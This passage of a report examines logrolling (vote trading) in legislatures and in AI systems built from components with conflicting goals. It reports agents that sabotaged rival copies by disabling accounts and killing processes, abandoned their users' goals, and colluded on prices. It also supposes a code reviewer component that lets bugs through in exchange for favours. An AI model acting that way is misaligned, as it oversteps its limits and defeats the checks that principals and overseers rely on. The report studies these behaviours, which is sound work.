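# Logrolling and extreme outcomes in AI systems built from components with conflicting goals

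## What is logrolling, and what counts as an extreme outcome?

Logrolling, or vote trading, is the trading of support across issues. One member of a group votes for something it would otherwise oppose, and another member does the same in return. Economists and political scientists have studied it for more than sixty years, mostly in legislatures. It matters for AI because some AI systems leave their decisions to several models or agents that can pursue different goals. In this report, such a system is a composite system, and each part that makes decisions is a component, whether it is a model, an agent or (if such things exist) a subagent inside one model. A principal is the person or organisation that a component or the whole system acts for.

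Components with conflicting goals have to settle their differences by voting, vetoes or bargaining, all of which allow deals. Some deals could be worse for every component than no deal. Others might produce an outcome more extreme than any component wanted, or close to what the most extreme one wanted. A deal that suits all the components may still be bad for the principal.

The word "logrolling" comes from the American frontier. Miller (1999), in *Logrolling*, an encyclopedia entry, traces it to settlers who took turns helping one another move logs too heavy to move alone. By 1809 commentators were using it as an insult for political trades. The word got its bad reputation from this political use. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, checked historical dictionaries and found nothing disreputable about the word when it referred to clearing land.

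### A swap between two legislators

Suppose a council has three members. Councillor A wants a bridge, B wants a clinic, and C wants neither. The bridge would leave A better off by 5 and cost B and C 2 each in taxes. The clinic would leave B better off by 5 and cost A and C 2 each. If the council votes on the projects separately, each fails two to one. So A offers to vote for the clinic if B will vote for the bridge. Both projects pass, A and B each gain 3 overall, and C loses 4.

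The three together have gained 2. If C had lost 4 from each project instead of 2, A and B would still have made the same trade, because their bargain doesn't depend on C's losses. C would then have lost 8, and the council as a whole would have lost 2.

One often-cited case of logrolling linked food stamps to farm subsidies. In May 1964, the New York Times described "a massive display of vote-swapping" in which big-city Democrats backed a cotton and wheat bill and the House also passed the administration's food-stamp bill (quoted in *All You Can Eat*, The American Interest, 2013). Stratmann's *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (1995) examined votes on subsidies for urban, labour and farm interests and found that vote-trading agreements were widespread.

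### The terms

An issue is a question the group can settle separately from others. Intensity of preference is how much a member cares about an issue, regardless of which side it takes. A member's ideal point is the policy it would choose if deciding alone. In *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, Guerrero and Matter (2016) place American legislators along a line and assume that each likes a position less the further it is from their ideal point. Researchers model AI agents in the same way. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), the simplest agent approves a proposal if the proposal is closer to its ideal point than the alternative is.

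The other terms are easiest to see in a menu of plans. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each with instructions to get the most points for its own group. One of the menus looked like this:

| Plan | Representative 1 | Representative 2 | Representative 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan P | 51 | 58 | 60 |
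| Plan Q | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Plan R | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The fallback is what happens if the members don't agree, often the status quo. The proposer is the member who chooses which offer goes to the vote. Majority rule requires two of the three members to vote yes, and unanimity rule requires all three. If each member votes for the option that gives them the higher payoff, plan Q beats the fallback under majority rule but fails under unanimity rule, because representative 2 would lose nine points.

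A veto player is a member whose consent is needed for any change from the fallback. Under unanimity everyone is a veto player, but a member can also hold a veto under majority rule, as a committee does when it controls which bills reach the floor.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change would help one member without hurting another. The fallback in the table fails this test because plans P and R are better for everyone. Plan Q passes because every other option gives representative 1 at least 20 fewer points. Efficiency is therefore a fairly weak standard, since an efficient plan can still leave someone worse off than before.

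### What a trade needs

Four conditions have to hold before members will trade support:

1. The group decides more than one issue.
2. Members differ in which issues they care about most.
3. The decision rule makes another member's support worth having.
4. Members have some way to keep their promises, or to hold each other to them.

An ordinary referendum lacks the conditions for logrolling. In "Simple Majority Voting", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) point out that a referendum voter does not know when the next such vote will come. The few votes he could collect from acquaintances would be too few to matter, and because the ballot is secret, he could not check whether anyone kept their word. He therefore votes according to his view of that question alone.

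The condition about intensity requires only that A care more about the bridge than the clinic, and that B care more about the clinic than the bridge. As Miller notes, there is no need to compare the strength of A's feelings with B's. That comparison matters only when judging whether the group as a whole has gained.

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the theory, explains that a trade can leave both traders strictly better off only if each gives up a pivotal vote, meaning one that changes an outcome. For this reason, when Guerrero and Matter searched 40 years of votes in the US Congress for signs of trading, they looked at votes with a margin of five or fewer. Under unanimity, every vote can block, so every member has something to trade. But in a laboratory experiment that Casella and Macé describe, a large fraction of the trades involved votes that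 were not pivotal, and these trades changed nobody's payoff.

The hardest part of logrolling is making promises that the other side can trust. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, imagine legislators who want dams making a deal with legislators who want a regulatory agency. The dams will remain once built, but the agency will need protection every year, and nothing obvious stops the dams' supporters from later voting to strip its powers. The agency's supporters can foresee this and may refuse the deal. A promise to vote for a colleague's bill next month is also hard to rely on, because the bill may change in the meantime and the legislator can claim that opinion at home has shifted, which the colleague can't easily check.

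Repeated dealing discourages cheating, because a member who cheats loses future partners. Weingast and Marshall think it is not enough where members have private information and nobody can list every contingency in advance. A committee that controls its own agenda protects a deal better, since it can refuse to let a hostile bill come to a vote. It is simpler to put both halves of the deal into one bill. Kuethe and Coppess (2014), in *Mapping the Fate of the Farm Bill*, recount how the food-stamp alliance moved towards this. In 1964 House leaders scheduled the two votes together without formally linking the bills, and in 1973 Congress passed a single act that covered both programmes. Packages of this kind are implicit logrolling, and so are party manifestos and coalition agreements. People can support them without having swapped votes with anyone.

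Even traders who keep their word face a threat from the people they left out. In the council example, C could propose keeping the bridge and canceling the clinic. A and C would each save 2, so the motion would pass. *Logrolling in an Institutional Context* (Ferejohn 1986) makes the general point that if a package needed a logroll to pass, some other package could have beaten it. Saying that a law "passed because of a logroll" therefore doesn't explain why this deal survived and its rivals did not. The explanation is usually the rules about who may propose what, and when.

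### The case for trading votes, and the case against

The classic argument for logrolling starts from a defect of majority voting, which ignores how strongly voters feel. Casella and Macé give an example with three voters. Ann would gain 12 from a proposal, Alex would gain 10, and Bob would lose 30. It passes by two to one, although the three together lose 8. If the group also decides other issues, Bob may be able to offer Alex support on one of them in return for a vote against the proposal. Buchanan and Tullock argue that a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter could often both gain from such an exchange. They think a national referendum to deny Southern Democrats free radio time might well pass, but the same measure would stand no chance in Congress, because the threatened minority would promise support on other issues in return for votes against it.

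Trading votes can also help pass worthwhile measures that would fail if voted on one at a time. In the township that Buchanan and Tullock describe, a hundred farmers share the cost of local roads, and only four or five of them depend on any given stretch. No road gets repaired if they vote selfishly on each one separately, but bargaining lets them get the roads repaired.

But logrolling can lead the township to repair its roads too well. A farmer needs the votes of only fifty others, so he weighs the tax he pays for the roads in his own bargain and treats what the remaining forty-nine pay as free money. Meanwhile, other farmers strike bargains that he must help pay for. The township ends up with better and more expensive roads than the people living along them would have chosen. Riker and Brams generalized this objection, arguing that vote trades benefit the traders at some loss to outsiders,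 and that everybody can end up worse off when everybody trades.

Defenders of logrolling reply that the waste comes from majority rule itself. American Affairs' *Earmarks*, an essay in favour of letting members of Congress fund local projects, argues that majority rule lets any fifty-one districts push costs onto the other forty-nine. This is partly right, but in the council example majority rule was in force all along, and C lost nothing until A and B made their deal.

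*Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) models how often vote trades help a whole committee, usually of eleven members. Two members may swap votes on two issues without knowing each other's preferences, and group welfare is the sum of everyone's gains and losses. With preferences drawn from an American survey on inequality and regulation, about 38.5% of trades help the group. The share is about 24.5% among voters who mostly do not care much, zero among voters who mostly care a great deal, and about 95% in a population built so that opponents feel strongly and supporters hardly at all.

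That last population is close to the one Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. Their argument holds when its premise is true, but the survey figures suggest that it often isn't. Jones's members trade without knowing one another's preferences, so better-informed members might do better. But Casella and Macé, whose review includes models in which voters have that knowledge, also conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient and that guarantees of gains depend on strong assumptions.

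### Four meanings of "extreme"

A claim that groups bargain their way to extremes can mean at least four things.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly worse outcome | Every member ranks it below another outcome they could have had | Each of three members gains 5 from its own project and pays 3 towards each of the other two, so all end up 1 down |
| Out-of-range outcome | It is not a mixture of the members' ideal points | One member wants to spend 10 on defence and nothing on welfare, another wants the reverse, and they agree on 10 for each |
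| Outlier-led outcome | It lies close to the ideal point of the member furthest from the rest | Members want to spend 2, 3 and 9, and the group spends 8 |
| High-magnitude action | It is large or risky in either direction, whatever the members wanted | A fund's managers, who all like big bets, put the whole fund into one currency |

An outcome can be out of range without being jointly worse. In the defence and welfare deal, total spending is 20, though each member wanted 10, so the deal is out of range. Suppose each member cares three times as much about its own budget as about the other's. Then both prefer the deal to a compromise of 5 and 5, and any other pair of budgets would hurt at least one of them, so the deal is Pareto efficient. If members instead judged outcomes by straight-line distance from their ideal points, then for any out-of-range outcome, they would all prefer some mixture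 of those ideal points. The out-of-range outcome would be jointly worse if that mixture were available.

Spending 8 when the members want 2, 3 and 9 is lopsided but efficient, because any cut hurts the member who wants 9. A jointly worse outcome can be as undramatic as inaction, such as when a legislature deadlocks over a budget that all sides would rather pass. Guerrero and Matter cite an estimate that the US government shutdown of 2013 cost at least 0.3% of that quarter's GDP. The fund's managers, by contrast, got exactly what they wanted, so a big gamble by a group doesn't prove that its members reached it by trading.

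Three of the four terms measure an outcome against the members' own wishes, and the fourth, "high-magnitude action", refers only to size or risk. None of them covers effects on people outside the group. Miller says a trade is unambiguously good only if it affects nobody else or if the traders perfectly represent everyone it affects, and he doubts that political trades often meet either condition.

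A composite system could miss the cost of a trade between its components. Suppose a company scores one component on new customers and another on server uptime. The two agree to support both a costly discount campaign, which attracts customers, and a room full of spare servers, which improves uptime. Both scores go up, but neither includes what the company spends.

The principal is sometimes better off if its components cannot make deals with each other. A company might use one component to write code and a second to find faults in it. If the reviewer lets bugs through in exchange for shorter submissions, the deal may serve both components' goals, but the company loses its check on the code.

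## Do AI systems contain parts that want different things?

Some AI systems contain conflicting goals because people put them there. If a buyer and a seller each send an agent to haggle over a bicycle, one agent's goal is a low price and the other's is a high one. Other cases are less clear. Agents with different roles on a team may all work for the same employer, and a committee of models may disagree only about facts. The idea that a single model contains subagents that bargain is still a hypothesis.

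### Agents serving different principals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market that the company ran among 69 of its employees. Its model Claude asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, and a Claude agent with a $100 budget then traded for that employee. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. They bargained mostly over prices, and each deal needed both parties' consent. The deals were binding because Anthropic had promised the employees that the exchanges would go ahead.

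Some employees got worse deals without noticing. In parallel runs of the market, a weaker Claude model represented about half of the employees. The weaker model sold a broken folding bike for $38, while the stronger model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents began to sabotage one another, disabling accounts and running scripts that killed rival processes. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% of 120 runs still ended in a truce. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to see which language performed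 best. In one case, the agents backing Go and TypeScript lost and handed the project to the agent backing Rust, although nothing compelled them to. This ended the conflict, but it meant that two of the three agents gave up on what their users had asked for.

Agents can keep promises to each other without an enforcer, but they don't do so reliably. In a pricing game from the same research, sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round three. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting benefits a player in any single round but mutual defection hurts both, agents that could talk to each other all defected at the same moment.

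None of these agents voted as a group. *Worse Together* (2026) lists settings that call for more joint decisions: researchers sharing a compute budget, developers working in one code repository, and personal assistants arranging a group booking. Agents in these settings have several things to settle together, so one could back another's request for computing time in return for support later.

### A team with divided roles

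Agents on a team that serves one principal have less to fight over. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend twelve hours building a fantasy game. Some swarms had set roles, such as programming, art direction and play-testing. In others, one agent was the CEO and assigned work to the rest. The games were bad under every arrangement.

Agents in such a team could bargain over whose code goes into the shared version and who fixes whose bugs. If a CEO can decide these questions alone, agents have little reason to trade favors for a colleague's support. Without a CEO, an agent may need a colleague's approval for its changes, and the colleague can ask for something in return. Agents can check the repository to see who kept a promise, but the principal can cancel any deal by changing the instructions.

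The agents in each swarm were all working toward the same game, and their problems were mostly failures of coordination. Conflict is more likely when each agent has its own jobs. In another of the company's experiments, agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of the 2.4 million requests they sent.

Parts with different goals don't always bargain. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyses actor-critic learning, a common way of training agents. The actor chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither aims at the reward itself, but the paper proves that in a one-step version of the problem, the pair behaves like a single agent that does. The two goals are designed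 to complement each other, so the parts have nothing to trade.

### A committee of models

Members of a committee may want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Each agent had some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. Single agents with all the facts were nearly always right.

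A committee of models that share a goal and settle only one question has no reason to trade votes. Committees built from copies of one model also tend to converge. Trading would make sense if, for example, one model had to cut costs, another had to reduce risk, and the committee decided many questions by majority vote. Promises to trade votes would be more reliable if the models could see one another's votes and expected to vote together again.

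Some committees merge their members' outputs instead of voting. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare two ways of doing this. Each model *i* gives every possible output *o* a probability Pᵢ(o) and has a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling multiplies them and rescales the result:

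P_linear(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

P_log(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Lee and colleagues count a model as better off if the merged system tends to produce outputs to which that model gave high probability, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose model 1 gives output A a 60% chance, B almost 40%, and C one in a million, while model 2 swaps the probabilities of B and C. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives A a 99.8% chance, and both models are better off. Averaging the probabilities leaves A at 60% and gives B and C about 20% each, so for each model, the merged system has a one-in-five chance of producing the output that model considered almost impossible.

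Averaging the members' probabilities can never help one member without hurting another, because it amounts to drawing a member at random and letting it choose the output. Logarithmic pooling can help every member, but only when there are at least three possible outputs. Both methods combine the probabilities by formula, so the members have no votes to trade, though a member that knew the formula might exaggerate its probabilities.

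### A single model with subagents

Lee and colleagues developed this mathematics mainly to describe the inside of a single model. They treat the model as a pool of subagents whose probabilities represent their goals. If such subagents bargained, they would bargain over what the model does next.

But one of their theorems also shows why it is hard to establish that subagents exist, because any model can be split into any number of distinct subagents. A model that gives two answers even odds could be an equally weighted pool of one subagent that favours the first answer 80 to 20 and another that favours the second by the same margin. Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 would work just as well. Lee and colleagues accept that these subagents need not match anything researchers could identify inside a trained network.

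They also prove that a model can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. Whether a deal is good for every component therefore depends on whether subagents count as components.

### Ngo's coalitional account

Richard Ngo, a co-author of that work and a former OpenAI researcher, has a broader theory that he calls coalitional agency. He thinks of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, each of which may also be a coalition. By "subagent" he means a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals.

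Ngo prefers this picture to expected utility maximisation, the standard model of a rational agent. An expected utility maximiser assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome, and it takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Ngo objects that the model separates beliefs from goals, although agents build both from the same concepts. For example, someone whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven must rethink that goal if he stops believing in souls. The model also poorly describes agents that act on rules of thumb learned by trial and error.

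His main complaint is that it leaves out conflict within an agent, when the biggest obstacle to one of the agent's goals is often another of its goals. Ngo says on his page on the website of the research programme MATS (*Richard Ngo*) that existing frameworks are poor at describing how agents model, merge with and threaten one another.

In Ngo's sketch, subagents bet on predictions in a market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He suggests they vote by random ballot, a rule taken from work on parliaments of moral theories. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so two subagents with different favourites can move their votes to a compromise that both prefer to the gamble. Ngo acknowledges that allowing bargaining gives a subagent an incentive to start from an extreme position, because the others will then concede more.

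A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that random ballot would produce a coherent agent. They had 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on pollution levels, and tested whether treating each country as one agent predicted how it would respond when citizens' preferences changed. The error was 89% smaller than when assuming no response if the median vote decided, and 95% smaller under a scheme that charges voters for the costs they impose on others. Under random ballot, where a randomly drawn citizen decides, it was 9% larger. However, these citizens could not bargain, and Ngo relies on bargaining to produce compromises.

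Much of the theory is speculative, as Ngo acknowledges. In an earlier version, he assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. That is a strong assumption about parts of a model, since researchers still debate how well whole models understand their situation. He also assumes that bargaining among goals shapes how they develop, but training may change a network regardless of what its subagents agree to. Ngo replies that advanced systems may be able to influence their own training, for example by selecting the data.

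The idea that subagents could make binding promises is the least secure part, since nothing outside the agent enforces them. Ngo suggests that an agent might keep its past commitments because it wants its future self to keep its current ones, but he treats this as an open question.

Critics object that agents needn't be built from subagents. A basic chess program searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, and dividing it into subagents explains nothing. An agent could also choose to act as a coalition of other agents would want, without having those agents as parts. Ngo compares this second objection to saying that economists could do without companies because individuals can sign contracts. Companies are still a useful unit of analysis, and he thinks coalitions are too. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't show that any particular model contains subagents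 that could trade favours.

### Why not merge?

Even if the components are real, they may not need to keep bargaining. If they can commit themselves fully, they could merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a group that acts as a single expected utility maximiser must be maximising such a sum. For components with utilities U₁ to Uₙ and positive weights w₁ to wₙ, the merged agent chooses the available outcome x with the highest value of:

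W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

This agent can't choose an outcome x if every component prefers another available outcome y, because every term in the sum would be larger at y. In the earlier example, three members each have a project, and building all three leaves everyone worse off. With equal weights, each project adds 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 to the sum, so the merged agent builds none of them.

A merger can still produce lopsided outcomes. If one member's utility counts ten times as much as each of the others', that member's project adds 10 × 5 − 3 − 3 = 44 to the weighted sum, so the merged agent builds it even though it leaves the others worse off. Members with a good enough fallback would refuse those weights. The principal has no such protection, because the sum includes the principal's interests only if some component cares about them.

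*Why Not Subagents?* argues that subagents will tend to make commitments that bring them closer to being a single agent. In its example, John and David are choosing a pizza, and both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. If either can veto a change, they will switch from mushroom to pepperoni but never between pepperoni and anchovy. Before they know which choices will come up, they could agree that John will accept a change from mushroom to anchovy if David will accept one from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking, as a single agent does. Their agreement is a logroll, and a logroll that included every member and every issue, and always held, would be much like a merger.

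Ngo replies that merging fails when bargaining is less than ideal. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how it is divided. They could toss a coin, but the loser would want to back out.

A critic replies that Alice and Bob might both accept an agent that gives the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, because each could expect more cake on average. Ngo agrees that this works for ideal bargainers. In practice, Alice and Bob have reason to lie about the costs, and whoever learns that they will get nothing has reason to defect. A friend of Alice's could also distort the result by selling the pair cheaper cakes on condition that Alice eats them.

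Merging is even harder if nobody can read the components' utility functions, as with neural networks. Defenders of merging suggest that advanced AI systems might learn to reveal their internals to one another verifiably, which would remove much of the difficulty. Until then, composite systems have to rely on bargaining, voting or an outside coordinator.

A coordinator is the closest practical substitute for a merger. *Worse Together* compared separate agents for each user with one coordinator serving everyone, across four environments. The separate agents often did worse, though the size and direction of the gap varied. They did worse partly because some agents stopped participating, some work went unfinished, and some requests never reached or influenced an agent. These results support using a coordinator, but they are only weak evidence that the separate agents had made bad bargains.

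### Where could logrolling happen?

| Kind of system | Several issues, valued differently? | Is another member's support worth having? | Could promises bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents serving different principals | Yes, if they share several resources | Yes, if joint decisions need votes or consent | Yes, with outside enforcement |
| Team with divided roles | Yes, if the principal scores roles separately | Yes, if one role can block another | Until the principal intervenes |
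| Committee of models | Yes, if goals differ and it decides many questions | Yes under voting, no under merging | Perhaps, with visible and repeated votes |
| Subagents in one model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Agents serving different principals are the most likely to meet all the conditions for logrolling, because their goals differ from the start. Anthropic's market nearly met them, but each trade needed only the agreement of its buyer and seller, so nobody had votes to exchange. The fight over programming languages involved only one issue, and agents could try to settle it by force.

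A team of AI agents meets the conditions for logrolling only in some circumstances, such as when a coder and a reviewer have separate targets and the coder needs the reviewer's approval. A standing committee could also meet them, but Anthropic's four-agent groups did not, because their members shared a goal. Nobody has yet shown that a single model contains parts that could trade with each other.

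## How can trades that each pay leave every member worse off?

The deal over the bridge and the clinic benefited both traders but harmed a third councillor. If every pair on a committee makes such deals, each member is also harmed by deals between others, and these losses can exceed the gains from their own deals for every member.

### Six bills, three swaps

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo sit on a committee and each sponsors two bills. They could be legislators, or components of an AI system that share a computing budget. Each bill that passes gives its sponsor 3 points and takes 2 points from each of the other members. If everyone votes sincerely, for the bills that benefit them and against the rest, all six bills fail two to one and everyone gets 0.

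Ada and Ben then agree that each will vote for one of the other's bills. Both bills pass. Ada and Ben each gain 3 from their own bill and lose 2 from the other's, so each comes out 1 ahead, while Cleo loses 4. Ada and Ben each make the same kind of deal with Cleo over their remaining bills.

| Swaps made | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada and Ben | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Ada and Ben, Ada and Cleo | 2 | −3 | −3 |
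| All three pairs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

After the last swap all six bills pass. Each member gains 6 from their own two bills and loses 8 from the other four.

Every swap was still worth making. A bill's value to a member does not depend on which other bills pass, so a swap adds 1 to both traders' totals whatever anyone else does. The last swap, for example, raises Ben and Cleo from −3 to −2. Foresight does not help much. Ada may foresee the outcome, but if she refuses every deal while Ben and Cleo trade, she ends up at −4.

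This is the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with trading in the role of defecting.

### When does universal trading hurt everyone?

Let each bill give its sponsor a benefit *b* and cost each other member *c*. A swap changes each trader's total by *b* − *c*, so it pays whenever *b* is greater than *c*. When all three pairs swap, each member has two bills of their own and pays for four others:

2*b* − 4*c* = 2(*b* − 2*c*)

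Everyone loses if *b* is less than 2*c*. The paradox therefore occurs only when *b* is between *c* and 2*c*. In the example, *b* is 3 and the limits are 2 and 4.

If *b* is 5 instead, each trader gains 3 from a swap and the bystander loses 4, so after all three swaps everyone is 2 ahead. The members make the same trades as before, but each bill now benefits its sponsor by more than it harms the other two combined.

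Riker and Brams's original example, as Casella and Macé describe it, works the other way round. Each of six bills has two supporters and one opponent, so sincere voting passes them all. Every member values two of the bills at 3, two at 2 and two at −4, for a total of 2. Pairs of members then swap votes to defeat bills they dislike. The first swap raises each trader's total to 4 and lowers the third member's to −4. After three swaps, all the bills have failed and every member's total is 0.

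Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading causes the trouble. Their example supports only the claim about systematic trading, because even the first swap lowers the members' combined total from 6 to 4. In the Ada and Ben version, the first swap lowers it from 0 to −2. Jones finds the same gap between private and group gains. If every strength of feeling is equally likely, members always want to trade their vote on the issue they care about less for a vote on the other. But a swap is worth overriding the majority only when the members making it care much more about one issue than the other.

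Riker and Brams hoped to explain a real failure that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had described in a 1935 book on American tariffs. Legislators set out to protect a few deserving industries and ended up protecting industries so indiscriminately that the policy no longer served its purpose. The story fits the theory well, but it does not show that every legislator or every industry ended up worse off.

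A short agenda is one of two features of a committee that can rule the paradox out. Casella and Palfrey (2015), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm*, prove that when a committee has only two proposals and each member starts with one vote on each, trading in pairs always ends in an efficient outcome. If trading changes the result, a majority prefers the new one.

The other is a committee in which no single vote matters. In another of their examples, five members each have a project worth 10 to them and −1 to everyone else. A project needs three votes to pass, and a swap between two members brings each of their projects only to two. No pair can gain by trading, so nothing passes, even though passing all five projects would leave every member 6 ahead.

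The six-bill loss can also come about without any promises. Casella and Macé describe a result by the economists Câmara and Eguia about a chair who decides how to package proposals. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have one project each, again worth 3 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the others. The projects fail if the chair puts them to the vote separately, and they also fail as a single package, which would leave everyone 1 worse off. So the chair cuts each project in half and makes a package for each pair of members, containing half of Ada's project and half of Ben's, for example. Each package gives the two members in the pair 0.5 each and leaves the third member 2 worse off. All three packages pass, and everyone ends up 1 worse off. These are the same swaps as in the six-bill example at half the size, but arranged by the chair.

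### Does unanimity prevent it?

Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox holds even under unanimity rule, where any member can veto a proposal that hurts them. They argue that under this rule, trades that would benefit everyone are not worthwhile for the traders, and the member who stays out is the one who gains.

The values in Riker and Brams's example show how this can happen. Every bill has one opponent, so under unanimity all six fail and everyone gets 0, although passing them all would give everyone 2. To pass a pair of bills, two members must each accept a bill that loses them 4 in return for one that gains them 2. Each loses 2 overall, while the third member, who likes both bills, gains 6. If all three pairs of members made such a deal, each member would lose 2 twice and gain 6 once, for a net gain of 2. But no pair has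 a reason to make its deal, whether or not the other pairs make theirs.

Riker and Brams called their case strictly a prisoner's dilemma. Uslaner and Davis reply that it is one, but not of the classical type. In the classical dilemma, as they see it, all the players would like to cooperate by trading but each is tempted not to, which describes the unanimity case. Under majority rule, the members need to cooperate by *not* trading.

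This result is compatible with the protection that a veto gives. Under unanimity, nobody can push Ada below 0 against her will. In the version with bills worth 3 and −2, Cleo will vote down Ada's and Ben's bills however much the two of them trade. But requiring unanimity on each separate bill can leave everyone at 0 when they could all have had 2. That outcome is jointly worse because everyone misses a gain, whereas the majority-rule version leaves everyone worse off than if they had done nothing.

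Giving every member a veto over the whole package deals with both problems in these examples. In a single vote on all six bills, members reject a package that would leave each of them 2 worse off and accept one that would leave each of them 2 better off. Nobody can benefit from the others' concessions while withholding their own, because the package passes or fails as a whole. But somebody still has to assemble the package, and Uslaner and Davis consider the difficulty of reaching agreement a more serious problem under unanimity than under majority rule.

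They think the paradox is inescapable except under very restrictive conditions, though they expect legislators to learn to escape it where trading would benefit everyone. The evidence they cite for learning is thin. In one set of interviews with members of the US House of Representatives, 68% of 22 newcomers and 81% of 21 longer-serving members said they were willing to trade votes. This may show that people become more willing to trade with experience, but it doesn't show that they learn which trades to avoid.

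### Majorities that displace one another

Under majority rule, Ada and Ben can do better than the three-way round of swaps by passing their own four bills and none of Cleo's. Each then gains 6 and loses 4, for a net gain of 2, while Cleo loses 8.

Cleo can respond by helping Ada cancel Ben's two bills, as the third councillor could in the bridge and clinic example. Ben can then join Cleo in cancelling Ada's bills, which returns the committee to where it began.

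| What passes | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Majority that prefers this to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Ada's and Ben's bills | 2 | 2 | −8 | Ada and Ben |
| Ada's bills only | 6 | −4 | −4 | Ada and Cleo |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ben and Cleo |

Political scientists call this a majority cycle. The committee has no Condorcet winner, which is an outcome that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Any package of bills loses to the same package with one bill removed, since two of the three members dislike each bill. Passing nothing is therefore the only possible Condorcet winner, but it loses to Ada and Ben's four bills. More generally, R. E. Park showed in 1967 that only the result of sincere voting can be a Condorcet winner, provided that members' views on one bill don't depend on whether the others pass.

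In an appendix to *The Calculus of Consent*, Tullock claimed that where logrolling is the norm, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes". Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, argued instead that vote trading is possible if and only if members' preferences produce majority cycles. Several others reached similar conclusions at about the same time, and Miller treats it as settled that logrolling is feasible only where majorities cycle. Koehler claimed that no deal is secure in principle, even if nobody upsets it, but he did not expect real legislatures to cycle frantically whenever members trade votes.

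Coleman and Ferejohn did not accept the equivalence. Coleman thought Park's assumptions, from which much of this work began, were unrealistically restrictive. In an unpublished 1974 note, Ferejohn denied that the existence of a Condorcet winner had any logical connection with whether trading settles down. *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) provides the strongest evidence for Ferejohn's view.

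They describe a committee of five voting on three bills, all of which pass three to two under sincere voting. This result is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other outcome in a majority vote, so it isn't part of a majority cycle. But two members who each hold a deciding vote can both gain by swapping votes. After three swaps, only one bill passes. Three of the five members prefer the original result, but no group can gain by trading further. So trading can occur without a cycle, and it can overturn a Condorcet winner.

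Part of the disagreement is about committee size. On a committee of three, any two traders are a majority, so if a swap benefits them both, a majority prefers the new outcome. On a committee of five, two traders are a minority, so a swap can benefit them both without a majority preferring the new outcome.

The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as a trade. In Koehler's argument, a member can break an agreement when a better one comes along, as Ada does when she drops Ben for Cleo. Casella and Palfrey treat votes as paper ballots that change hands. Once Ada and Ben have exchanged ballots on their four bills, Ben holds two of the three ballots on each of his own, so Ada and Cleo cannot cancel those bills. The cycle stops at its second row, leaving Cleo at −8. In a composite system, the design would determine which kind of trade is possible. Components could lock in a deal like Ada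 and Ben's if they can sign over their votes, but if they can only make promises, either one could break the deal for a better offer.

### Where trading stops

Casella and Palfrey call the list of who holds which votes a vote allocation. An allocation is stable if no group of members can exchange votes among themselves and reach a result that each of them strictly prefers. Stable allocations are easy to construct. For example, an allocation in which one member holds a majority of the votes on every bill is stable, because the others have nothing to offer that member. Casella and Palfrey therefore asked whether members who start from an ordinary allocation would ever reach a stable one by making only trades that benefit them immediately.

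Their main theorem is that some sequence of such trades always does, for any number of members and bills. If every profitable trade has at least some chance of happening, the committee is certain to reach a stable allocation eventually. The proof uses a score for each member *i*, which adds up the votes the member holds on each bill *k*, weighted by how strongly they feel about it:

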